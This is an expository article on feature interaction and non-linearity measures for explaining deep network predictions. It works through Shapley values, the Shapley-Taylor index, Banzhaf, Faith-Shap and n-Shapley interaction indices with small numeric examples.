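# Feature interaction and non-linearity measures for explaining the predictions of deep networks

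## What is a feature interaction, and how does it differ from non-linearity and correlation?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, an image or a table row, into an output, such as a sentiment score or a predicted price. The parts of the input (words, pixels, table columns) are its features. Feature attribution divides an output among the features, giving each a number for its contribution. But a feature's contribution often depends on the other features. For example, the word "good" normally raises a sentiment model's score for a film review, but after "not" it should lower the score. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) defines a feature interaction as a case where the effect of one feature on the outcome depends on the value of another.

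Deep networks probably contain many interactions. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, expected this because these networks are good at building filters and other higher-order representations from raw inputs like pixels. Even one unit inside a network can create an interaction. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which cannot be written as a function of x₁ alone plus a function of x₂ alone. Raising x₁ from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the output when x₂ is 1, but leaves the output at zero when x₂ is −3.

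Looking for interactions is also useful in practice because some tasks require them. A sentiment model that handles negation properly must combine the negating word with the word it modifies, and Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that if no such interaction is detectable, the network needs fixing.

### Baselines and the value function

Measuring what a feature contributes requires the output without that feature. Most networks cannot run with part of the input missing, so attribution methods replace the feature with a stand-in value, called the baseline. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: zeros, the average of the data, a random draw from the training set, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. For their sentiment model, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed a word by replacing the numbers that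 represent it inside the network with zeros.

The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With no features present, it gives the baseline output, v(∅), and with all features present, the ordinary prediction. A model with d features has 2^d possible sets S.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three versions of v(S). The single-baseline version replaces each absent feature with one fixed value. The marginal version averages the output over replacement values drawn from the data, regardless of the values of the features still present. The conditional version averages only over replacement values that are plausible given the features still present. For a ten-room house, for example, the replacement floor area comes from other ten-room houses. The marginal and conditional versions agree in general only when the features are statistically independent,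 so the choice between them matters a good deal when features are correlated.

### The interaction in "not good"

Take an imaginary sentiment model and a two-word review. Positive outputs mean praise.

| Words present | Output v(S) |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" | 0.6 |
| "not" | −0.1 |
| "not good" | −0.5 |

An additive model's output is a sum of separate functions, each of a single feature. If this model were additive, the two words together would give 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The actual output is −0.5, and the difference of −1.0 is the interaction.

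The general formula is the discrete derivative. For features i and j, and a set T of other features already present (the context), it is

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

Here T is empty and the sum is −0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = −1.0. This number is also the amount by which one word changes the effect of the other. "Good" adds 0.6 on its own but subtracts 0.4 when "not" is present, a change of −1.0. "Not" subtracts 0.1 on its own and 1.1 when "good" is present, which is also a change of −1.0. The two changes are always equal, so the interaction belongs to the pair and has no direction from one word to the other.

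With more features, the result can vary with the context. In *Technical Note*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of the two eyes of a face, whose interaction depends on the rest of the face and should be absent without it. An interaction index is a rule that gives each group of features one number for its joint effect. Most indices average the discrete derivative over contexts in some way.

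Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, give the standard reading of the sign of an interaction, in which a positive interaction means that two features complement each other and a negative one means that they are redundant. This reading suits players who earn money together, but not the phrase "not good", where the interaction is strongly negative although neither word repeats the other's information.

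Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, separates such cases by comparing a feature's effect on its own with its effect in context. The effect of "good" is 0.6 on its own and −0.4 in context, and Oh labels a word "reversed" when its effect changes sign in this way. Other labels cover features that the context amplifies, makes redundant or switches off.

Oh also shows that we cannot always distinguish these mechanisms from an interaction value alone. For example, suppose one model outputs 1 if at least one of two switches is on, and we explain it at an input where both are on. Another model outputs 1 only if both switches are on, and we explain it at an input where just one is on. If a coin flip sets each absent switch, the discrete derivative is −0.25 for both models. Yet in the first model each switch can replace the other, while in the second the switch that is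 off blocks the one that is on.

### Möbius coefficients and Shapley values

The discrete derivative in the empty context has a name of its own, the Möbius coefficient; other names for it are the Harsanyi dividend and the Harsanyi interaction. It is the effect of a group of features that none of its smaller subgroups accounts for. For a group S,

m(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

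where |S| is the number of features in S. For the review, m(good) = 0.6, m(not) = −0.1 and m(not good) = −1.0. The two single-word coefficients are the main effects, the parts of the output due to each feature acting alone. Adding up the coefficients of every group inside S gives back v(S) exactly (with v(∅) counted as the coefficient of the empty group), and here 0.6 − 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.5.

The same scheme extends to larger groups. For three features, m measures how much the interaction between two of them changes when the third is added. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a zero here rules out only a simultaneous interaction of all three, and any two of them may still interact. Möbius coefficients are difficult to use because there are so many of them, more than a billion for a thirty-word review.

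The Shapley value compresses all this into one number per feature. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and record how much the output changes when feature i arrives; the Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that change over all possible orders. Written as a sum over the sets S that could precede feature i,

φᵢ = sum over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

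The Shapley value is the only rule for scoring features that has these four properties: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output (efficiency), interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model.

A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Good" contributes 0.6 when added first and −0.4 when added second, an average of 0.1. "Not" contributes −0.1 when added first and −1.1 when added second, an average of −0.6. The two values sum to −0.5, as efficiency requires. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent calculation, in which the members of each group share its Möbius coefficient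 equally. Each word takes half of the pair's coefficient of −1.0, so "good" gets 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and "not" gets −0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6.

A user who sees only 0.1 and −0.6 would conclude that "good" is faintly positive and "not" is fairly negative. An additive model in which "good" always adds 0.1 and "not" always subtracts 0.6 would have the same Shapley values and the same output for "not good", even though it does not represent negation. *TT-FSI* (2026) calls interactions invisible to standard analysis with SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley-based tools. Strictly, the scores include the interaction, but nobody can separate it from the main effects afterwards.

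It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. Across eight real tabular datasets and six kinds of model, Oh found that 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels for how they act. This suggests that equal scores for unlike behaviour are common, although the exact share depends on thresholds that Oh chose, and the datasets had far fewer features than a long text or an image. At least one clear case exists for text. In a network trained on movie reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues measured an interaction for the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" equal to 0.778 of the total change in output.

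### The continuous counterpart

For continuous features, the analogue of the discrete derivative is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how fast the slope of the output in xᵢ changes as xⱼ grows. If it is zero everywhere, the two features do not interact. Integrating it over the rectangle between the baseline and the input, with the other features held fixed, gives the discrete derivative exactly.

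Words do not vary smoothly, but Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, provided a way round this. Give each feature a dial z between 0 and 1, treat the setting as the probability that the feature is present, and take the expected output. For the two-word review the result is

0.6·z(good) − 0.1·z(not) − 1.0·z(good)·z(not).

The formula's coefficients are the Möbius coefficients, and the mixed second derivative is −1.0 at every setting of the dials. With three or more features, this derivative generally depends on the other dials. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives one way to reduce it to a single number, by turning all the dials together from 0 to 1 and averaging the derivative along the way. The result is the Shapley interaction index, a weighted average of the discrete derivative over contexts.

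### Non-linearity, interaction and correlation

People often run these three ideas together. Non-linearity is any departure of a response from a straight line or flat plane. Interaction is a departure from additivity. Correlation is a statistical association between variables in the data, and it exists whether or not anyone has trained a model. Three small functions keep them apart, here at the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 with single baselines of zero:

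| Function | v(x₁ only) | v(x₂ only) | v(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² | 4 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The sum of squares x₁² + x₂² is non-linear but has no interaction, because the effect of x₁ is the same whatever x₂ is. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, count any sum of single-feature functions as additive, even if the individual functions are non-linear.

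The product x₁ · x₂ is an interaction. A linear function is always additive, so every interaction is also a non-linearity, though it may be easy to miss. When either feature is held fixed, the product is linear in the other, so plots that vary one feature at a single setting of the other would show only straight lines.

The score for the product also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). The two features share the credit equally when the baseline is (0, 0), but x₂ gets all of it when the baseline is (1, 0), because x₁ then has the same value in the baseline and the input. The same change of baseline reduces the discrete derivative from 1 to 0. A zero for one input and one baseline is therefore weak evidence that a model is additive.

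The plain sum x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, even if x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated in the data. But correlation can still affect the interaction score, depending on the value function. Fumagalli and colleagues worked out the interaction for a linear model whose two inputs follow a joint normal distribution. It is zero with a single baseline or a marginal value function, but not with a conditional one. Suppose both inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the model is x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1). Given that x₁ is 1, the expected value of x₂ is 0.5, so the conditional value v(x₁ only) is 1.5, and so is v(x₂ only). The value is 2 with both inputs and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1.0, the same score as for "not good", even though nothing in this model interacts.

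Correlation can also make an interaction hard to distinguish from non-linearity. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) gives the example of the product x₁ · x₂ when the two inputs are always equal, which makes the product indistinguishable from the square of one feature. A decomposition based on conditional averages assigns x₁² to the first feature and x₂² to the second. These add up to twice the product, so the decomposition corrects the total by assigning the pair something like −x₁ · x₂, the opposite of the true function.

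The effects of interaction and correlation on how well features predict an outcome can cancel out. König and colleagues construct two datasets and measure what share of the outcome's variation the features predict. In the first, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the features are independent. In the second, it is x₁ + x₂ + √6 · x₁ · x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both, each feature alone predicts half of the variation and the two together predict all of it. Comparing only these shares would therefore show no cooperation between the features in either dataset.

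### Origins

The concept of interaction comes from agricultural statistics. Fisher and Mackenzie (1923), in *Studies in crop variation. II. The manurial response of different potato varieties*, examined whether the effect of a manure depends on the potato variety, which is a question about interaction. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, their paper contained the first published analysis of variance table, which divides the variation in measurements among its sources. The table had entries for main effects and interactions.

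Game theorists developed the idea separately, with players and winnings in place of features and outputs. Grabisch and Roubens wrote in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999) that, as far as they knew, nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before. Fujimoto and colleagues instead credit Owen, whose 1972 paper contained an index for pairs, and note that two other researchers rediscovered it twenty years later.

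Grabisch and Roubens derived interaction indices from axioms, as Shapley had done for single players. They required an index to be linear in the game and to give zero to any group containing a player who adds the same amount to every coalition. These two conditions alone imply that the index for a group of two or more is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives and that every interaction in an additive game is zero, but they do not determine the weights. Grabisch and Roubens determined the weights by adding a symmetry axiom and an axiom linking larger groups to smaller ones. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues replaces that last axiom with efficiency.

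## How does the Shapley-Taylor index divide a prediction among features and groups?

The Shapley-Taylor index is a compromise between Shapley values, which give one number per feature and hide the interactions, and Möbius coefficients, which show every interaction but are too numerous to read. The user chooses an order of explanation, k, and the index scores every group of up to k features. A thirty-word review gets 30 scores at k = 1, 465 at k = 2 and 4,525 at k = 3. For any k, the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output.

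### How to compute the scores

Dhamdhere and colleagues use one rule for groups smaller than k and another for groups of exactly k features. A smaller group's score is its discrete derivative in the empty context, which is its Möbius coefficient. At k = 2, for example, a word's main effect is the change in output when that word is added while all other words are absent.

For a group of k features, put all d features in a random order. The context T consists of the features that come before every member of the group. Compute the group's discrete derivative in that context, and average the result over all possible orders. The discrete derivative of a pair is the formula from the previous section, and for a group S of any size it is

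δ_S v(T) = sum over all subsets W of S of (−1)^(|S| − |W|) · v(T with W).

Going through the orders one by one is unnecessary. A set T is the context whenever its members come first, some member of S comes next, and everything else follows. This happens in |T|! · k · (d − |T| − 1)! of the d! orders, which gives the closed formula

I(S) = (k/d) · sum over all T that do not overlap S of δ_S v(T) / C(d − 1, |T|),

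where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. At k = 1 this is the Shapley value. At k = d the only group of size k contains every feature, its context is always empty, and all the scores are Möbius coefficients.

To see the rules at work, add the word "very" to the imaginary review "not good".

| Words present | Output v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "good" | 0.6 |
| "not" | −0.1 |
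| "very" | 0 |
| "not good" | −0.5 |
| "very good" | 0.9 |
| "not very" | −0.1 |
| "not very good" | −0.5 |

Take the pair "not" and "good" at k = 2. In two thirds of the orders "very" does not come before both of them, so the context is empty and the discrete derivative is −1.0, as before. In the other third "very" is already present, and the derivative is −0.5 + 0.1 − 0.9 + 0 = −1.3. The average is −1.1. The same calculation for every group gives these scores:

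| Group | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| not | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| very | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| very, good | | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| not, very | | −0.1 | 0 |
| not, very, good | | | −0.3 |

Each column adds up to −0.5, the output for the whole review. The pair "not" and "very" has a score of −0.1 at k = 2, even though these two words interact only when "good" is present. This score is a third of the three-word coefficient of −0.3, which has its own row only at k = 3.

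### The five axioms

Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that this is the only index with five particular properties. Linearity, symmetry and efficiency carry over from the Shapley value, with groups of up to k features in place of single features. Linearity here also means that multiplying a model's output by a constant multiplies every score by that constant. The other two are:

- Dummy: if a feature adds the same amount to every set of other features, its own score is that amount, and every larger group that contains it scores zero.
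- Interaction distribution: if a model gives a constant output when all of a group T is present and zero otherwise, then a smaller group inside T scores zero, unless it has k features.

For each group T, the proof uses a simple model u_T that outputs 1 if every feature in T is present and 0 otherwise. Any value function with a baseline output of zero is a weighted sum of these models, with its Möbius coefficients as the weights. Because the index is linear, its scores for these simple models determine its scores for every model.

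So consider one u_T. A feature outside T never changes the output, and by the dummy axiom any group containing such a feature scores zero. That leaves T and the groups inside it. If T has fewer than k features, interaction distribution gives zero to all the groups inside it, and efficiency then requires T itself to score 1. If T has k features or more, only its subgroups of exactly k features can have a score. They must share a total of 1, and by symmetry they share it equally, so each gets 1/C(|T|, k). Adding up over all the simple models, a group S of k features has the score

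I(S) = sum over all T that contain S of m(T) / C(|T|, k).

For "not" and "good" this is −1.0 plus a third of −0.3, which is −1.1 again.

The averaging rule satisfies the efficiency axiom because the scores add up correctly in every single order, even before averaging. In any order, the last k members of T to arrive have a discrete derivative of 1 for u_T, and every other group of k features has a derivative of 0. Weighting the orders unequally would therefore still give an efficient index, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out, but the symmetry axiom rules this out.

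The interaction distribution axiom is the most debatable of the five. In the published version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues explain why they needed it. Suppose k = 2 and the model is u_T for a pair of features. Symmetry gives each feature the same score a, the pair has a score b, and efficiency requires only that 2a + b = 1. The interaction distribution axiom sets a to zero, so the pair gets all the credit. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) presents an alternative that takes the Shapley values of Shapley values, which gives the pair one half and each feature one quarter. Anyone who thinks a single feature deserves some credit for what it does jointly with others has no reason to accept the axiom, or to be persuaded by a uniqueness proof that relies on it. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) calls the axiom much less natural than Shapley's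 original ones.

### The link to Taylor series

A Taylor series recovers a function's value at one point from its value and derivatives at another. The idea was there from the start, since Agarwal (2019), in *A New Interaction Index inspired by the Taylor Series*, presented the index to game theorists in these terms. The function to expand is the expected output from the previous section, in which each feature i has its own dial zᵢ. Owen called it the multilinear extension, and its general formula is

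f(z) = sum over all S of v(S) · (product of zᵢ for i in S) · (product of 1 − zⱼ for j not in S).

When every dial is at 0 or 1, f equals v. Now turn all the dials together, and let g(t) be the value of f when every dial is at t. Then g(0) is the baseline output and g(1) is the prediction. Taylor's theorem, applied at t = 0 and stopped before order k, gives

g(1) − g(0) = g′(0) + g″(0)/2! + … + g^(k−1)(0)/(k−1)! + R,

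where the remainder R is the integral from 0 to 1 of (1 − t)^(k−1)/(k−1)! · g^(k)(t) dt.

Because f is linear in each dial, differentiating twice with respect to the same dial gives zero, so the jth derivative of g contains only mixed derivatives in j different dials. Every group of j features appears j! times, once for each order of differentiation, which cancels the j! in the denominator of the jth term. That term is therefore the sum, over all groups of j features, of their mixed derivatives at zero. These derivatives are the Möbius coefficients, so they are the index's scores for groups smaller than k.

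The remainder splits in the same way, and the share of a group S of k features is its Shapley-Taylor score:

I(S) = integral from 0 to 1 of k(1 − t)^(k−1) · (mixed derivative of f in the dials of S, with every dial at t) dt.

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove this by checking it on the simple models u_T. The result also has an intuitive explanation. At k = 1 the formula is Owen's integral for the Shapley value. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the derivative at t in game-theoretic terms, as the expected contribution of a feature when each other feature joins with probability t. For larger k, we can give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which also puts the features in a random order. The factor k(1 − t)^(k−1) is the probability density for the first arrival among the k members of S. By time t, each feature outside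 S has arrived with probability t. The integral therefore equals the average over random orders.

The formula also gives more weight to small contexts in the scores for groups of size k. At k = 2, the factor is 2(1 − t), which falls from 2 at the baseline to 0 at the full input. With ten features, a pair's score gives the empty context a weight of 0.2 and the context with all eight other features a weight of about 0.02.

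The Shapley-Taylor index differs from a Taylor series of the network because it puts all the curvature in the response to a single feature into that feature's main effect. In the function x₁² + sin x₂ + x₁ · x₂² with baselines of zero, a simplified version of an example from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the index at k = 2 treats x₁² and sin x₂ as main effects and x₁ · x₂² as the interaction. A Taylor series would count x₁² as a second-order term and break sin x₂ into infinitely many terms.

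### A model with one three-way interaction

Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the index with the model

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c · x₁ · x₂ · x₃,

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. At k = 2 the main effects are 1 each, because any feature on its own gives an output of 1. For the pair x₁ and x₂, the discrete derivative is zero in the empty context and c when x₃ is present. Since x₃ comes before both of them in a third of the orders, the pair scores c/3, and so do the other two pairs.

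The Taylor series confirms this. With every dial at t, the expected output is g(t) = 3t + ct³. The first-order term is g′(0) = 3, the sum of the three main effects. The total change is 3 + c, so the remainder is c, which matches the integral of (1 − t) · 6ct from 0 to 1. For a single pair, the mixed derivative is ct, and the integral of 2(1 − t) · ct over the same range is c/3.

Giving each pair a third of c is a sensible way to divide the total, but it does not describe the effect a pair has without the third feature. If c is −3, the output with all three features present is 0, the main effects are 1 each and the pairs score −1 each. A user might add the scores for x₁, x₂ and their pair, and predict an output of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when only these two features are present. The true output is 2, because no two features in this model interact without the third.

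### Scores in text models

Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the index on a convolutional network trained to score the sentiment of film reviews. They computed scores for word pairs in a hundred test sentences and picked out pairs with large interactions. Besides the negation example mentioned earlier, they report four cases. The scores are fractions of the total change in output from the baseline.

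| Sentence | Their interpretation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Watching these eccentrics is both inspiring and pure joy" | "both" strengthens "inspiring" | 0.1 |
| "A crisp psychological drama (and) a fascinating little thriller" | "crisp" is stronger at the start of a review, next to "A" | 0.48 |
| "With three excellent principal singers, a youthful and good-looking diva" | the interaction has the opposite sign to the main effects | −0.224 |
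| "Australian actor/director John Polson and … make a terrific effort" | praise in the third person counts for less | −0.545 |

In the "crisp" example, "A" has a main effect of almost zero, so a list of main effects would not show that the word matters. For the singers, the paper uses the term "complementarity", although on the standard reading of signs, two positive words with a negative interaction are redundant.

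These examples show that the index can find interactions that make sense to a reader, but they are weaker evidence about the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose them because they were interesting, and do not say how many of the negations in the hundred sentences produced the expected interaction. They also came up with some of the interpretations after seeing the scores. For example, they attribute the low weight of third-person praise to reviews usually being in the first person, which is plausible, but they did not test this by rewriting the sentence. The scores were also computed at k = 2, so the 0.48 for "A" and "crisp" may include effects that depend on a third word, such as "drama".

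The exact formula requires the model's output for every subset of words, so they first used a gradient-based attribution method to select a few influential words and then looked for interactions only among those. That first step could miss a word whose positive and negative effects cancel out.

The second text model was QANet, which answers a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph. It ran on SQuAD, a standard set of such questions. Earlier work had checked whether networks like this ignore important words in the question, but not which words in the paragraph the networks match to the question's words. The pair scores show these matches. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacts with "percent" in the paragraph. In another, "total touchdowns" in the question interacts with the same phrase in the paragraph. A good reader would make both matches, but we can't tell from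 two examples how often the network does so.

More recently, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applied the index to the internal activity of a small language model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder re-expresses the activity of several layers as a combination of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers scored these directions singly and in pairs at the ReLU units, then removed some of them and measured how much the model's performance dropped. Removing directions according to a much simpler measure of their own gave qualitatively similar results. This gives some support to the simpler measure, which they needed because the computation required for the Shapley-Taylor index grows exponentially with the number of directions.

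### The cost of a fixed order

At k = 2, every effect that involves three or more features goes into the pair scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this and call the scores of size-k groups reductive. The Shapley value has the same defect to a greater degree, since it folds all interactions into the scores of single features. Raising k reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer and takes more computation.

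Two examples from Dhamdhere and colleagues show how much information the index can lose. A majority vote among n features outputs 1 if at least half of them are present, and a product outputs 1 only if all of them are. At k = 2 and with more than two features, both models have main effects of zero and every pair scores 2/(n(n − 1)). They correctly conclude from the scores that the majority vote is "all about interaction", but the scores don't distinguish it from the product.

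Tsai and colleagues constructed a case where the scores are even less informative. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair reduces the group's output by p units because some pairs do not cooperate. A group of s people, with s at least 2, therefore produces s − p · s(s − 1)/2. If p is 0.2, all eleven together produce 11 − 0.2 · 55 = 0. At k = 2, the main effects are zero because nobody can do the task alone. The 55 pair scores are equal and must then add up to zero, so each is zero, even though a group of five produces 3 units. If p is 0.1, each pair scores +0.1, which suggests that people help one another, although each additional pair reduces output by 0.1.

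Part of the trouble is that the main effects depend only on what a feature does alone. Tsai and colleagues agree that zero correctly describes what one person achieves alone, but they want a score that also reflects what a person adds to larger groups, and they consider a value near 1 more reasonable for that. Using k = 3 does not solve the problem. Each pair then scores 1.8, which is what two people produce, and each triple scores −0.6 to bring the total back to zero.

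An unusual baseline can distort the scores in the other direction. In another example, eleven members of a family can each run a wind turbine. Each turbine costs less to build the more they build, so one would expect positive interactions. But the family already owns one turbine, so a single member who joins has no building costs and earns the full 3 units. The index gives each of the eleven members this main effect of 3. Together, these main effects add up to far more than the family can earn in total, so each pair gets a score of −0.29 to make up the difference.

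The same thing can happen in a network. A word's main effect at k = 2 is the network's response to that word with every other word blanked out, an input quite unlike the reviews it was trained on. If the response is odd, the pair scores are distorted too, because efficiency forces them to compensate. Tsai and colleagues also tried to predict the output for each group in the task example by adding up the scores inside it. This gave the correct output only for the empty group, for one person and for all eleven. In general, a Shapley-Taylor explanation of order k is guaranteed to be exact only for sets of fewer than k features and for the full input.

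Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the index top-distributing because it passes every larger interaction to the largest groups it scores. They observe that whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. The index keeps main effects free of any interaction, which some users want, but it may mislead someone who wants to know what a particular pair of features does.

The problem of absorbed effects disappears if the model has no more than k features. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applies the index to classifiers that take an image and a text, treating each as a single feature. Each main effect is the change in the predicted class's score when the original image or text replaces a reference version, and the pair score is the remainder. With two features there are no larger groups to absorb, so the pair score is a pure interaction. The method averages over references, but the pair score still depends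 on which ones are chosen. The method also displays each part as a percentage of the total magnitude, and these percentages do not show whether the image and text reinforced or opposed each other.

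## Why do other interaction indices give different numbers for the same model?

Most interaction indices average the same discrete derivatives, but they weight the contexts differently and have different rules about what the scores should add up to. No index has replaced the others. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), for example, gives formulas for both the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap.

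### Six sets of scores for one model

Take a model that outputs 1 if all four of its features are present and 0 otherwise, and score it at order 2.

| Index | Weight on contexts with 0, 1 and 2 other features | Each pair | Each single feature | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
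| Faith-Shap | 3/10, 2/5, 3/10 | 3/10 | −1/5 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3 |
| n-Shapley (n = 2) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1 |

The discrete derivative of a pair is 1 when the other two features are both present and 0 in every other context, so each pair's score is the weight the index gives to that context. The output is 1, so only the indices whose scores sum to 1 are efficient here.

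The multilinear extension gives the same pair scores. With every dial at t, the pair's mixed derivative is t², the probability that both other features are present. The Möbius coefficient is its value at t = 0, and the Banzhaf index is its value at t = 1/2. The other indices are weighted averages of t² over the range from 0 to 1. Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − t), Faith-Shap uses 6t(1 − t), and the Shapley interaction index weights all values of t equally. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that if each other feature is independently present with probability t, averaging the resulting Banzhaf scores over all t gives the Shapley interaction index.

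Telling all the indices apart takes four features. For a product of three features, the Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap all give each pair 1/2, while Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3.

### The Shapley interaction index

This is the index that Grabisch and Roubens derived from axioms in 1999. Treat the group S as a single player, put this player and the remaining features in a random order, and compute the group's discrete derivative with the features that come before it as the context. Averaging over all orders gives

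I(S) = sum over all T that do not overlap S of [ |T|! (d − |T| − |S|)! / (d − |S| + 1)! ] · δ_S v(T).

A fused pair is equally likely to land in any of d − 1 positions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the index therefore gives every context size equal weight. It averages the mean derivative among contexts with no other features, the mean among contexts with one other feature, and so on.

The recursive axiom fixes these weights. It requires a pair's score to equal the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In the imaginary review "not very good", the Shapley value of "good" is −0.4 when "not" is always present and 0.75 when "not" is always absent. The pair's score is therefore −1.15, compared with −1.1 under Shapley-Taylor.

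In exchange, the index loses efficiency. Its scores for single features are the Shapley values, which already add up to the whole change in output, so any interaction scores are extra. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the excess grows with the number of interacting features. In a product of n features, each pair scores 1/(n − 1), so the pair scores add up to n/2. With twenty features, that sum is 10, even though the model's output never exceeds 1.

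Zhang and colleagues show that the index's scores for all pairs containing feature i add up to the change in output when i is added last, minus the change when i is added first. This property explains some of the index's odder results. If all the features are interchangeable, the model affects the pair scores only through this difference.

The majority vote among three features is such a case. The output is 1 if at least two features are present. The first vote to arrive changes nothing, and neither does the third, so every pair has a Shapley interaction score of 0. The Shapley-Taylor score is 1/3. Both are averages of the same two derivatives:

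- With the third feature absent, the derivative is 1, because the two features reach a majority only together.
- With the third feature present, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either of the two is enough.

The Shapley interaction index weights these two derivatives equally and gets 0. Shapley-Taylor gives the first a weight of 2/3 and gets 1/3. The 0 is a correct average for two features that need each other when the third is absent and replace each other when it is present. The 1/3 does not show the replacement. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the 0 a failure because it suggests that a majority vote involves no pairwise interaction. They also call the Shapley interaction index's three-way score of −2 non-intuitive, but it is the most informative number in this example because it gives the change in the pair's derivative, from 1 to −1, when the third feature is added.

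The same cancellation occurs in Tsai and colleagues' example of eleven people working on a task, when each pair reduces the group's output by 0.1 units. The first person adds nothing because the task needs two people, and the eleventh adds nothing because the losses from the new pairs cancel the benefit of having another person. The Shapley interaction score of every pair is 0, even though every extra pair lowers the output.

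### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf index gives every context the same weight:

I(S) = (1 / 2^(d − |S|)) · sum over all T that do not overlap S of δ_S v(T).

This amounts to flipping a fair coin to decide whether to include each of the other features. Most sets contain about half of those features, so the index mainly reflects contexts of that size. In a thirty-word review, contexts with only a few words missing get almost no weight, although they most resemble real reviews.

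The Banzhaf index satisfies the recursive axiom but is not efficient, even for single features. In the product of four features, each feature alone scores 1/8, so the scores sum to 1/2 although the output is 1. The index instead satisfies 2-efficiency, which requires that when two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score equals the sum of the two original scores. Merging two features of the product leaves a product of three, in which each feature scores 1/4, which equals 1/8 + 1/8. The Shapley value breaks this rule because it gives the merged feature 1/3 and the two original features 1/4 each. The property matters when the division into features is arbitrary, for example when a tokenizer splits a word into two pieces.

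### n-Shapley values

One way to make the Shapley interaction index efficient is to subtract the pair scores from the Shapley values. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) extended this idea to groups of any size in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. At order 2, a pair keeps its Shapley interaction score, and a single feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. For the product of four features, this is 1/4 − ½ · (3 · 1/3) = −1/4.

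For higher orders they use a recursion. Let Δ(S) be the Shapley interaction score of a group S. At order n, a group of n features scores Δ(S). A smaller group keeps its score from order n − 1, plus a correction:

B(n − |S|) · sum of Δ over all groups of n features that contain S.

The coefficients B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6, B(3) = 0 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence from number theory, and they are exactly the values that keep the total equal to the change in output. The product of four features then gets these scores:

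| Order | Single feature | Pair | Triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | | |
| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | | |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

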